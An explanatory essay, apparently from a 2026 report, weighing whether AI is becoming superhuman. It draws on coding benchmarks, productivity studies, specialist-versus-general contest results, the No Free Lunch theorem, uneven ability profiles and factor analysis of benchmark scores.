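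The models that score similarly on the older version score very differently on the newer one. By Cognition's October figures, DeepSeek's model gets less than half its older score, while Opus 5.5 scores about a sixth lower. The best score rose to 49.1% in November, for Claude Fable 5.2, according to the comparison in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A maintainer would therefore accept about half of Claude Fable 5.2's changes, or somewhat more.

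The best model's 49.1% is measured against a standard set by people who know their own projects intimately and had a working week to refine each task. A capable programmer seeing the code for the first time would fail some of the criteria too, so the score doesn't mean the model is half as good as a human. It shows that the model falls well short of a perfect contributor, but we would need to know how human newcomers score to say whether the model does worse than they do.

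### More code, but not much more software

If AI were already superhuman at software the way Stockfish is at chess, companies that use it should be producing far more software. They are at least producing more code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

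That is good evidence that the extra code was not junk. It is weaker evidence that the firm got twice as much done, because developers told to double a number may split their work into smaller pieces. A change can also be pointless but not faulty enough for anyone to reverse it.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

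A simple calculation shows how both figures can be true. Suppose that writing code takes up a share f of the work behind a release and that AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, which corresponds to a rise of 180%. If everything else takes as long as before, the number of releases grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/2.8)

This comes to 1.3 when f is about 36%. On those assumptions, even instantaneous coding would raise releases by only about 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, review the changes and deal with customers. The 36% is only an illustration, since real projects are less orderly and 180% is the top of the range. Still, modest results don't necessarily mean the AI is weak, because even an AI that wrote flawless code in a second would run into the same limit if it did nothing else.

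Downloads depend on something else again. People have only so much use for another calendar app, however good its code.

### What should count as superhuman?

AI has met the easiest standard, which is speed. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a piece of code in one go and need to look up less. This comparison excludes the tasks they fail, and a programmer can lose an afternoon to a plausible but wrong answer that an agent returned in ten minutes.

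AI is often cheaper as well. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens (pieces of words) that Claude Fable 5.2 reads and $40 per million that it writes. A job in which it read two million tokens and wrote 200,000 would cost $24, less than many American programmers earn in half an hour. If only half of such attempts succeeded, each success would cost $48, plus the cost of finding out which ones had worked. That extra cost is almost nothing if a test can check the code, but higher if a senior programmer has to read it. Heavy use is also expensive. Udinmwen reports that some researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents, which might be good value, depending on what the agents produced.

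Contest rank is the standard most like a chess rating, because programming contests set short, exact problems and mark the answers automatically. FrontierCS 2, from the University of California, Berkeley, is a harder test of the same general kind. Its designers took 48 published computer science papers, deleted the code for each paper's main contribution and asked agents to write something better within five hours and without internet access. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the researchers' own code on 28 of the 48 (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*). Kinniment and colleagues likewise found that, on coding and optimisation, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. The best models therefore already match or beat experts on tasks where a numerical score decides the winner.

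Running a software project requires much more. Someone has to choose what to build, notice when the plan is wrong, keep the code in a state that people can work on, and take responsibility for the result years later. AI has produced some very large pieces of software. Anthropic says its newest models helped its engineers with software migrations (moving a program to a new system or language) that would otherwise have been infeasible, and TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* reports that the models built an operating system from scratch. Both are impressive, but an engineer can describe fairly exactly what a migration or an operating system has to do, while a large part of running a project is knowing what to ask for.

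People are still ahead on that part of the job. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Designing an evaluation is a bit like planning a new product, because the hard part of both is seeing what would be worth having. AI is not yet superhuman at software by this standard, and FrontierCode suggests that it does not yet match a good maintainer either.

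Developers may be able to turn some of this judgement into something a computer can score. A list of a maintainer's criteria could serve as a reward in training, just as a test does, and models might then learn to write thorough and tidy code as they learned to write correct code. But this would take a lot of expert work. The first FrontierCode's 150 tasks took over 6,000 hours, at more than 40 hours a task, and training would need many more tasks. A list of criteria also couldn't quickly settle whether a design will still suit its users in five years.

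## Do specialised systems outperform general ones?

Marking criteria that experts write for programming tasks would not help train a model in tax law. If every field needs its own expert work, the best AI in each field might be one built for it. Goldfeder and colleagues, including the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue on general grounds that specialised systems will perform better.

### Why focus might win

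Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the human mind is a collection of specialised abilities. Evolution made humans good at what their survival depended on, such as moving about, planning and understanding what they see. These skills feel easy to us, but computers have struggled with them, even though they play superb chess, which most people find hard. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. The mind seems general, Goldfeder and colleagues conclude, only because people don't notice what they can't do, so humans are a poor model for a machine that can do everything.

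A developer has a limited amount of computing power, and whatever it uses for one task isn't available for another. If it spread that power over infinitely many tasks, each would get nothing. Goldfeder and colleagues see the same trade-off in biology, where a species that tolerates several habitats never has the ideal traits for any of them, and in business, where competition removes firms that aren't good enough at what they sell. They would use separate AIs for tasks as different as protein folding and doing laundry.

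Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with a goal called Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, or SAI. An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. If two systems learned to read X-rays better than any radiologist, but one needed a week of training and the other a year, the first would be closer to SAI. They expect two methods to help. One is self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data by predicting some parts of it from others. The other is a world model, which lets the system simulate the results of an action before taking it.

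SAI is less of an alternative to general AI than it sounds, since most people would call a machine that could learn any useful job general. The definition does not specify whether the machine keeps everything it learns, like a person with several professions, or produces a separate system for each task, as AlphaZero's training method did for chess, shogi and Go. Goldfeder and colleagues favour separate systems, with developers building the strongest specialists they can and connecting them where necessary.

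The point about scarcity assumes that the specialist and the generalist have equal budgets and that nothing learned for one task helps with another. Neither has to be true. Suppose that each of 100 fields can pay for £10 million of training. A specialist model in one field gets £10 million, while a general model sold to all of them gets £1 billion. If only 2% of the general model's training is useful in a given field, that is still £20 million of useful training, twice the specialist's budget. The figures are invented, but on these assumptions the general model does better whenever more than 1% of its training is useful in the field.

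Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, had reached a similar conclusion in 2017 by a different route. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he objects to the picture of intelligence as a ladder, with humans above animals and machines soon to climb above humans. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but that doesn't place it above us. Kelly thinks that minds combine many kinds of thinking, each with its own scale, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. He also cites an engineer's maxim that no design can be the best at everything, and he expected AI to turn out as industrial machinery has. After two centuries, machines as a class can beat people at running speed, lifting and precise cutting, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

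But something can be ahead on many separate scales at once, as an adult is both taller and heavier than a toddler. Kelly's maxim also compares general machines with specialised ones, while a superintelligence only has to outperform people. A general model could lose every game to Stockfish and still beat the human world champion. So one general system could surpass humans in every field, even if a specialised system is always better in each.

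### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns programs that search for a high value among a finite set of points, each with a hidden value, by checking one point at a time. According to the theorem, if we average over every possible assignment of values, all programs that never check the same point twice do equally well, so a clever search is on average no better than blind guessing.

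A small example shows why. Three points, A, B and C, each have a value of 0 or 1, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible assignments. We can leave out the assignment with no 1s because there is nothing to find. A program checks A, then B, then C, and stops at the first 1.

- In four of the remaining seven assignments A is 1, and the program needs one try.
- In two of them A is 0 and B is 1, and it needs two tries.
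- In the last one only C is 1, and it needs three tries.

The average is (4 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 3) / 7 = 11/7, or about 1.57 tries. Any other order gives the same average, because swapping the letters only relabels the same seven assignments. Adapting to earlier results can't improve the average either, since every result is zero until the program stops.

The tie depends on treating all the assignments as equally likely. Suppose instead that the one in which only C is 1 has a probability of 1/2 and that each of the other six has a probability of 1/12. The averages are now:

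- for the order C, A, B: 1 × 3/4 + 2 × 1/6 + 3 × 1/12 = 4/3, or about 1.33 tries
- for the order A, B, C: 1 × 1/3 + 2 × 1/6 + 3 × 1/2 = 13/6, or about 2.17 tries

Starting with C is now clearly better. The main reply to people who use this theorem against general AI is that the real world resembles the second case. Nearby towns have similar weather, and a cup that was on the table a second ago is usually still there. Most of the assignments in the theorem's average have no such pattern, and nobody needs a machine that can learn them. A system designed to exploit patterns can do well on a great many useful problems, though it will do badly on noise. Legg and Hutter's intelligence score, for instance, gives simple environments more weight than complicated ones, so the theorem's conclusion that all systems tie doesn't apply to it.

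If the theorem ruled out general AI, it would also rule out general science, because averaged over all possible worlds, a careful experimenter does no better than someone tossing a coin. Goldfeder and colleagues have good grounds for using it against definitions of AGI that require skill at anything computable, but it is much less of a problem for a system that only has to handle the tasks people care about.

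### General or universal?

The two sides argued about this publicly in December 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", and Elon Musk agreed with him. Universal intelligence would mean acting well in every environment a computer could simulate, which nobody expects of a person. Hassabis made the weaker claim that a brain with enough time, memory and data could learn anything computable.

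Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people don't have this weaker kind of generality either. They doubt that a brain could imitate every computer, even in principle. Even if it could, they argue, limited memory, time and attention would allow a person to learn only a tiny fraction of possible tasks. Kelly had made much the same objection, pointing out that the theory of universal computation assumes unlimited memory and time.

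They are right about actual people, but they measure generality as a fraction of all possible functions, and almost all of those functions have no pattern. Someone who could train as a nurse, a carpenter or a judge is general in the sense that matters to an employer, and a machine with the same range would be general enough to compete for any of those jobs.

Goldfeder and colleagues also note that planning is intractable in the worst case. A program that had to plan in arbitrary environments could need impossible amounts of computation, whereas a specialist can exploit the structure of its own field. But a general system can exploit structure too if it first works out what kind of problem it faces.

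### When tasks interfere

A more practical difficulty is that training on one task can make a network worse at another, which researchers call negative transfer. A network learns through many small changes to its parameters, and its tasks share those parameters. Let g₁ be the gradient for the first task, meaning the direction of change that would increase the error on that task fastest, and let g₂ be the gradient for the second. A training step of small size η on the first task moves the parameters by −ηg₁, which changes the error on the second task by roughly

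−η (g₁ · g₂)

When the two gradients point in similar directions, the product in brackets is positive, so the error on the second task falls as well, which is called transfer. When the gradients conflict, the product is negative and the error on the second task rises.

Only experiments can show which effect dominates. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) reports that retraining all of a model's parameters on chemistry brought large gains on the target tests but severe losses on others, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. This interference harmed the breadth of a model that researchers were turning into a specialist, so it does not show that a model that learns chemistry alongside everything else would be worse at chemistry.

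*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) comes closer to testing that. It compares a large model covering many sciences with Biology-Instruction, a specialised model trained on the same biological information. On a test of protein fluorescence, the broad model scored 78.14 and the specialist 2.57. On a test of protein function, they scored 72.70 and 19.79. The broad model was also much bigger, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from breadth and how much from size. But severe interference should have lowered its scores, since it had so much else to learn.

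Developers can reduce interference by dividing up the network. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of text to only a few of them. NVIDIA's general model Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters but uses only 55 billion at a time. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that a general model might match a specialist in this way, because it would be specialising internally.

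This concedes a lot, because if one model can contain its own specialists, the case for specialisation no longer implies that the best system for folding proteins and the best system for folding laundry will be separate machines. It only implies something about how to arrange the inside of a network. A company that trains and sells such a model as a unit has built a general system with uneven abilities, however its experts divide the work.

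Many developers combine the two approaches by starting with a broad model and tuning it for a particular field, perhaps because accuracy matters more there, a smaller model would be cheaper to run, or the industry has its own rules about data. *DBES* (2026), a benchmark that measures how far the experts in these networks specialise, calls this common practice "general-then-specialized". Most of the specialised models in recent contests were built this way, so the contests mainly test how much the tuning adds.

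### Programming contests

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, a specialised system that OpenAI entered in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). The IOI sets six programming problems worth 100 points each, and contestants may submit up to 50 solutions to each problem. To build o1-ioi, OpenAI trained its general model o1 further on hard programming problems and added a hand-designed procedure for choosing which solutions to submit. The system split each problem into its separately scored parts and generated 10,000 solutions for each part. It then ran the solutions on test inputs that the model wrote, grouped those that gave identical outputs, and submitted the best solutions from the highest-ranked groups.

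The special preparation improved the model's results. The extra training raised o1's rating on the contest website Codeforces from 1673 to 1807, and the full selection procedure raised it to 2214. At the Olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points and finished near the middle of the field. Submitting solutions at random would have earned about 156.

OpenAI then tried o3, a later general model, on the same Olympiad problems. It scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360, and reached a rating of 2724 on Codeforces. OpenAI generated 1,024 solutions for each problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation, rather than sorting them with a hand-designed procedure. During training, o3 had learned to check its own work, sometimes by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its answers with those of the faster one.

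The comparison favours o3, which was newer and had much more training. It doesn't establish whether contest training would have improved o3 too, but it does show how quickly a specialised system can lose its lead. All of OpenAI's special preparation added 541 points to o1's rating, and o3, the next general model, was rated another 510 points higher.

Specialised systems became competitive again in 2026. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) report in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* that a version of Nemotron 3 Ultra tuned for contests scored 535.4 at that year's International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), while the best human scored 498.27. No AI system had beaten the top contestant before. The run was unofficial, but it took place during the contest and under the same limits on time, submissions and internet access. Hardware was not limited,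 and NVIDIA used up to 760 of its own processors.

Even so, the tuned model was not the strongest at solving a problem in one go. Ficek and colleagues compared several models on single attempts at the 2025 problems:

| Model | Kind | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | General | 66.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, tuned on GLM-5.2's solutions | Contest specialist | 59.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 56.8% |
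| Nemotron 3 Nano, tuned | Contest specialist | 48.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | General | 45.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | General | 21.7% |

The tuned Ultra learned from GLM-5.2's worked solutions but still scored below GLM-5.2. Much of NVIDIA's winning score came from its search method. In each round, the system generated hundreds of programs, submitted ten that differed from one another, and used their scores to guide the next round. On the 2025 problems, five rounds raised an earlier tuned version's score from 304 points to 502. The same sort of search can also help a general model. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) reports that large-scale generation and selection brought the general model gpt-oss-120b up to gold-medal level on the 2025 problems. GLM-5.2 might therefore have beaten NVIDIA's specialist with the same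 search, but Ficek and colleagues ran only their own model at the 2026 contest.

Tuning helped the small model most. Nano uses only 3 billion parameters at a time, but contest training more than doubled its score, putting it slightly ahead of the untuned Ultra, which uses about 18 times as many parameters. A business that needs one skill may therefore do better to buy a small specialist, even when a general model is more capable.

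### The Mathematical Olympiad

Purpose-built systems also took an early lead at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes two from Google DeepMind. AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's learning method to proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points in 2024, one short of gold, solving four of the six problems but neither of the two in combinatorics. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. AlphaGeometry 2 then solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, but some other problems took up to three days, whereas students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

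A year later, general language models from two companies scored 35 points each, enough for gold. The models read the original problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit. OpenAI's Alexander Wei said that his company had not reached this level through "narrow, task-specific methodology", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*. In his announcement, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, Wei also said that the model had no tools or internet access.

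Google's winner was less purely general. Luong and Lockhart (2025) explain in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google gave this version of Gemini extra training on theorem-proving, a collection of good solutions, and general tips for IMO problems. Like o1-ioi, it was a general model with special preparation. But Google no longer used the separate geometry program, the formal language, or the human translators.

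The order was even clearer in 2026. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that combined the general model Nemotron 3 Ultra with two mathematical specialists made from it. The entry scored 30 of 42 points, one above the threshold for gold. A language model from the Chinese social media company RedNote scored all 42 (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Only seven of the 666 human contestants did so, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (*Наздогнав людей*, "It has caught up with people", 2026).

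InternetUA also reports that the investor Deedy Das gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI and to a system from the mathematics company Axiom Math, and that all four got full marks. Das ran this test himself, without the Olympiad's graders, but if his marks are right, the contest is now too easy to separate the best general models from the best specialised mathematics systems. The software around a model also affects its score. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes a model plan, check and revise its work over many rounds. In the report's audited results for the 2026 problems, every model with room to improve scored higher in this system than in its maker's own coding agent.

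Moshkov and colleagues found one advantage in using several differently trained models. In their experiments, a second model could solve problems that the first could not, while doubling the first model's attempts added little. A specialist can therefore be worth having even when it isn't the best model overall. However, special training did not remove every weakness. The system's own checkers gave its proofs about 32 points in total, two more than the official graders did, and the whole difference came from two problems where the graders gave only one point out of seven.

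### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, had seen many such reversals by 2019, when he wrote the essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that methods that improve with more computing power tend eventually to beat methods that depend on researchers' knowledge of a field. The lesson is bitter for the researchers, who spend years building their expertise into a program and then see a simpler one overtake it. When AlphaZero arrived, this happened to the engineers who had tuned Stockfish's formula for scoring chess positions.

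Goldfeder and colleagues agree with Sutton's essay but argue that it doesn't count against specialised systems. They write that as computing power grows, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a program that predicts their shapes, but the program will still benefit from working only on proteins. AlphaZero supports this reading. It had almost no human knowledge of chess beyond the rules, and the copy that beat Stockfish played only chess.

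Sutton's lesson is therefore about knowledge that people write in by hand, and the programming contests fit it well. o3 made o1-ioi's hand-designed selection procedure unnecessary. NVIDIA's 2026 entry also used extra steps for the live contest, including a final round with 1,000 candidate programs per problem. Ficek and colleagues later repeated the contest five times with their standard procedure and averaged 521.72 points, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8. The live attempt scored 535.4, well within that range, so the extra steps may have added nothing.

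The lesson still puts specialists at an indirect disadvantage. If computing power matters more than expertise, a company that knows a field well loses part of its advantage over one that owns more computers. General developers' resources are also growing fast. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which adjusts computing power for better algorithms, rises about tenfold a year. They multiply a factor of 1.5 for better hardware by 2.5 for greater investment and 3 for better algorithms, and round the result down. At that rate, if specialising helped a system as much as ten times more training would, general systems would catch up in about a year unless the specialised one also improved. Its developers can avoid this by starting again from the latest general model, as NVIDIA did, but then most of their progress depends on progress in general models.

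### Medicine, biology and forecasting

Contests have exact rules and quick scoring, which suit general models trained by reinforcement learning. General models also often outperform language models given extra training in one field, even in fields with their own vocabulary and scarce data, where specialists might be expected to stay ahead for longer.

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a small general model tuned for medicine understood medical jargon less well than the original and was more overconfident about it. The tuning had made the model rely too heavily on the parts of it that respond to jargon, rather than reorganising its knowledge. *PsychePass* (2026) finds that general models such as GPT-5.2 substantially outperform models built for psychological counselling. The counselling models remain competitive on empathy, probably because their developers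 concentrated on it.

*Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tests whether models can reason from experimental evidence, including images. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, and the four that specialised in science averaged 25.0%. The two groups also differed in size and training, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of specialisation alone. Only four models were specialised, so one or two weak ones could account for much of the gap.

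Programs built from the start for one kind of data are harder to replace with general ones. AlphaFold is an example in biology. Intern-S1-Pro's protein scores suggest that broad models are starting to learn from such data too, but the specialist it beat scored 2.57, and beating AlphaFold would be much harder. Specialised weather programs may be similarly hard to replace. DeepMind's GraphCast, from 2023, learned from about four decades of global weather records and predicts numbers on a grid, a task where skill with language helps little.

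Medicine also has programs of this kind, each analysing a single type of data. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, connected such programs to a general language model. Their system weighs the findings, checks them for conflicts, and refers the case to a doctor when its uncertainty is too high. The combination did significantly better than either the general model or the specialised programs alone on three kinds of clinical decision.

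This resembles a language model that calls a chess engine, except that the general model also contributes much of the judgement. To a patient, it would look like one very broad system, but the hospital would still have to buy, test and update each specialist program separately, and would need a new one for any kind of data the existing programs couldn't read.

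## How uneven are the abilities of the strongest models in 2026?

The general models that now win mathematics and programming contests are not equally good at everything. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls AI abilities "jagged" because leading systems can excel at hard tasks and fail at easier ones. In February 2026, these systems' weaknesses included counting objects in a picture, reasoning about physical space and recovering from simple mistakes during long tasks. If AI were on course to surpass people at everything, gaps like these should be closing.

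### Three famous problems

Mathematics is AI's strongest field. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that tightly limits how far the prime numbers can stray from their expected spacing.

In the same month, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Multiplying two large n-by-n grids of numbers therefore takes about n^2.25 steps and no fewer. Doubling n multiplies the number of steps by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the method students learn. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2.

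The third result came on 4 December, when OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture held that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, without creases. OpenAI's papers construct "exotic" spheres that match it only continuously, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

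It isn't clear whether general models or specialised systems produced these results. GeekRadar credits the third to an internal OpenAI model, which outsiders can't test on other tasks. "Proved with AI" could also describe the work of a general model, a program built for proofs, or a mathematician using both. General models seem more likely, given their success at the Mathematical Olympiad. Genewein and colleagues also list several similar results among the things frontier models in 2026 can do at high cost. These include a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups.

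### Freelance work and voting questions

The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. An agent's score is the share of projects on which its result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

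An AI as good as a human freelancer would probably score well below 100% on this index, because if two equally good freelancers did the same projects, each would match or beat the other at least half the time. Still, a client who gave every project to Claude Fable 5.2 would get worse work than a freelancer's on most of them, and would have to check every project to find out which ones.

Chatbots also make mistakes on questions that need no special skill. Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about voting logistics. In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). The rate was one in ten for ChatGPT and one in three for Claude. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used Claude's developer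 interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web.

Anthropic's models therefore did worst on an easy task and best on a hard one. A careful volunteer with the right web page could answer the voting questions, but the answers vary by place and change between elections, so a model relying on its training can easily give an outdated answer.

### A profile of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* describes such a profile more systematically by scoring AI systems against a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on human ability tests. They adapt tests that psychologists give to people and award up to ten points for each ability.

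| Ability | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a connected text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reordering a short list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Remembering a user's correction next time | 0 | 0 |
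| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Noticing what is wrong in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Keeping to a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

No scores for the models of late 2026 seem to have appeared, so the table is more than a year out of date. Even updated scores would miss much of the progress since then, because the profile measures where a system falls short of an educated adult but not how far it exceeds one. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a successor that proved a famous conjecture would score no higher in that subject. The profile also leaves out physical skills, because Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure only mental abilities.

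The total score is harder to defend than the profile of separate scores. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether a system that can't retain anything new is generally intelligent, however well it scores on other abilities. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) similarly objects that adding up the scores lets great strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another.

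A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would fix that problem but create another. GPT-5 would score 0 overall because it scores 0 on memory, and a single point for memory would raise its overall score to about 49 out of 100. The same point would raise the simple total from 57 to 58. Neither measure describes the change well, so it's better to look at the ten scores separately.

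### Time horizons in different fields

Time horizons measure a model's abilities in different fields on one scale, human working time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated them from existing benchmark results. For some benchmarks, METR had results on tasks of different lengths, so it could fit its usual curve. For others it had only an overall score, so it assumed the curve was as steep as the one for its software tasks and looked for the horizon that would produce that score, given how long the tasks take people. On the software tasks, each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, so a model that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed about 35% of the time on two-hour tasks.

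In 2025, models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, contest mathematics and programming, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. When models had to use a computer's screen or web pages, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. Inaccurate mouse clicks may partly explain the gap, since they accounted for 75% of failures on OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks. But horizons were also short on the other benchmark, where models could read a page's underlying structure.

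Computer use was improving about as fast as programming, so it would stay behind by a fixed time. A 50-fold gap is between five and six doublings, which is a lag of nearly two years if each doubling takes four months.

Driving was improving much more slowly. METR used a different measure for it, the time between failures of Tesla's self-driving software, and this took about 20 months to double. In that time, a software horizon that doubles every four months would grow 32-fold. Tesla's software is built only for driving, so its slow progress is evidence that driving is hard for machines, not that general models are bad at it. Driving is also only one kind of physical work, and robots that cook or repair pipes may be improving faster or slower.

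The comparison is from July 2025, when software horizons were measured in minutes; METR now reports 27 hours. It also leaves out most jobs. METR notes that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that these benchmarks barely test the key skills of either. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes them easier to train on. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

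### The common factor in benchmark scores

These comparisons make AI look like a collection of separate talents. Comparing models with one another gives almost the opposite impression, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on the rest. Psychologists found the same pattern in people more than a century ago and named the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. Factor analysis measures how strong the pattern is:

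1. List the models in rows and the tests in columns, and rescale each test so that its scores have the same average and spread.
2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. It is 1 if their scores rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.
3. Find the weighted combination of tests that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. This is the first factor.
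4. Divide the variation it accounts for by the total.

If there are n tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the first factor's share is

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The share is one third for three unrelated tests, which have no common factor, and 80% for three tests when every pair has a correlation of 0.7.

(Strictly, steps 3 and 4 describe principal component analysis. Factor analysis proper first sets aside the variation that is peculiar to each test, but the two methods usually give similar pictures.)

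Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a public leaderboard as it stood in July 2026, using 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 tests. Some were the same model at different levels of effort. The average correlation between tests was 0.79. For that correlation, the formula gives 81% as the share of variance explained by the first factor, and the measured share was 79%. Zhu also compared the factors with those from random data of the same shape, and only the first was larger than chance would produce.

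Several other studies also find a dominant factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports the highest share of variance for that factor, but used only five tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used many more models, and an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, described by Kearns (2026) in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used even more.

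| Study | Models | Tests | First factor's share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |

In people, a single factor usually explains 40% to 60% of the variation in test scores. Not every study of AI finds a single factor. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found one that explained almost 70% of the variation, but kept up to three factors. Kearns describes a study of 29 models that found separate factors for language modelling, comprehension and reasoning. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to tests that don't cover a broad enough range of abilities. Psychologists needed decades to assemble a suitable range for people, and AI may need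 a different one.

Models' abilities can be uneven by human standards even if their scores share a strong common factor. If every model's score on a test of spatial reasoning fell by 40 points, all the correlations would stay the same. Every model could be superhuman at algebra and very bad at reading maps, and the first factor could still explain 90% of the differences between them.

### One ability or many investments?

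Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, but customers want all of them, so developers improve each one separately. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

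A common factor can appear in models' scores just because the models were released at different times. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, newer models are trained with more data, more computing power and better methods than older ones. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between scores on different tasks.

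Zhu tried to remove this effect by subtracting the part of each test score that could be predicted from the model's release date, then repeating the analysis on what was left. The first factor's share of the variation that tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for that fall runs from −5 to 33 percentage points, so we can't tell whether the effect of time is large or close to zero. Kearns made a similar adjustment for model size on an older leaderboard, and Zhu reports that the average correlation there fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

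Some of the common factor therefore seems to remain after both adjustments. But the adjustments can't rule out the contingent explanation, because a rich company may improve its model's abilities in mathematics, coding and law at once and release a model that beats a poorer rival's model from the same month in all three.

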